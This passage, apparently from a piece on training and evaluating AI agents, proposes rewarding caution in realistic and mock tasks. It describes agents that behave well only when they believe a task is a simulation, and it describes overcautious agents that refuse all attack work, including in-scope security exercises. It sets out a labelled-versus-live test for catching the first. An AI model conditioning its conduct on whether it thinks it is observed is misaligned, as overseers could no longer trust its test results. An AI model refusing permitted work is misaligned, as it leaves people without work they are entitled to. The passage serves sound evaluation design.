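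The same method could cover uncertainty about what is real. Some tasks would contain mixed signs, such as a fictional company whose website has real customers, and the agent would earn the reward by checking or asking before it acted. Builders should also reward care in settings that are obviously mock. Letting an agent use a colleague's card in a simulated shop because no money moves teaches it that using colleagues' cards is acceptable. An agent that refused to carry out any attack would be useless for legitimate security exercises, so builders need pairs of tasks that differ only in whether the target is in scope.

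All these tasks are still simulations, and an agent may learn to recognize them as tasks where caution is rewarded. To check, the builder can run unfamiliar tasks in two versions, one labelled as a simulation and the other as a live system, and compare the rates of harmful action. A large difference means that the agent's good conduct depends on whether it thinks the task is real. A small difference is reassuring only if the agent believed the labels, so the builder also has to monitor how the agent behaves in real use.
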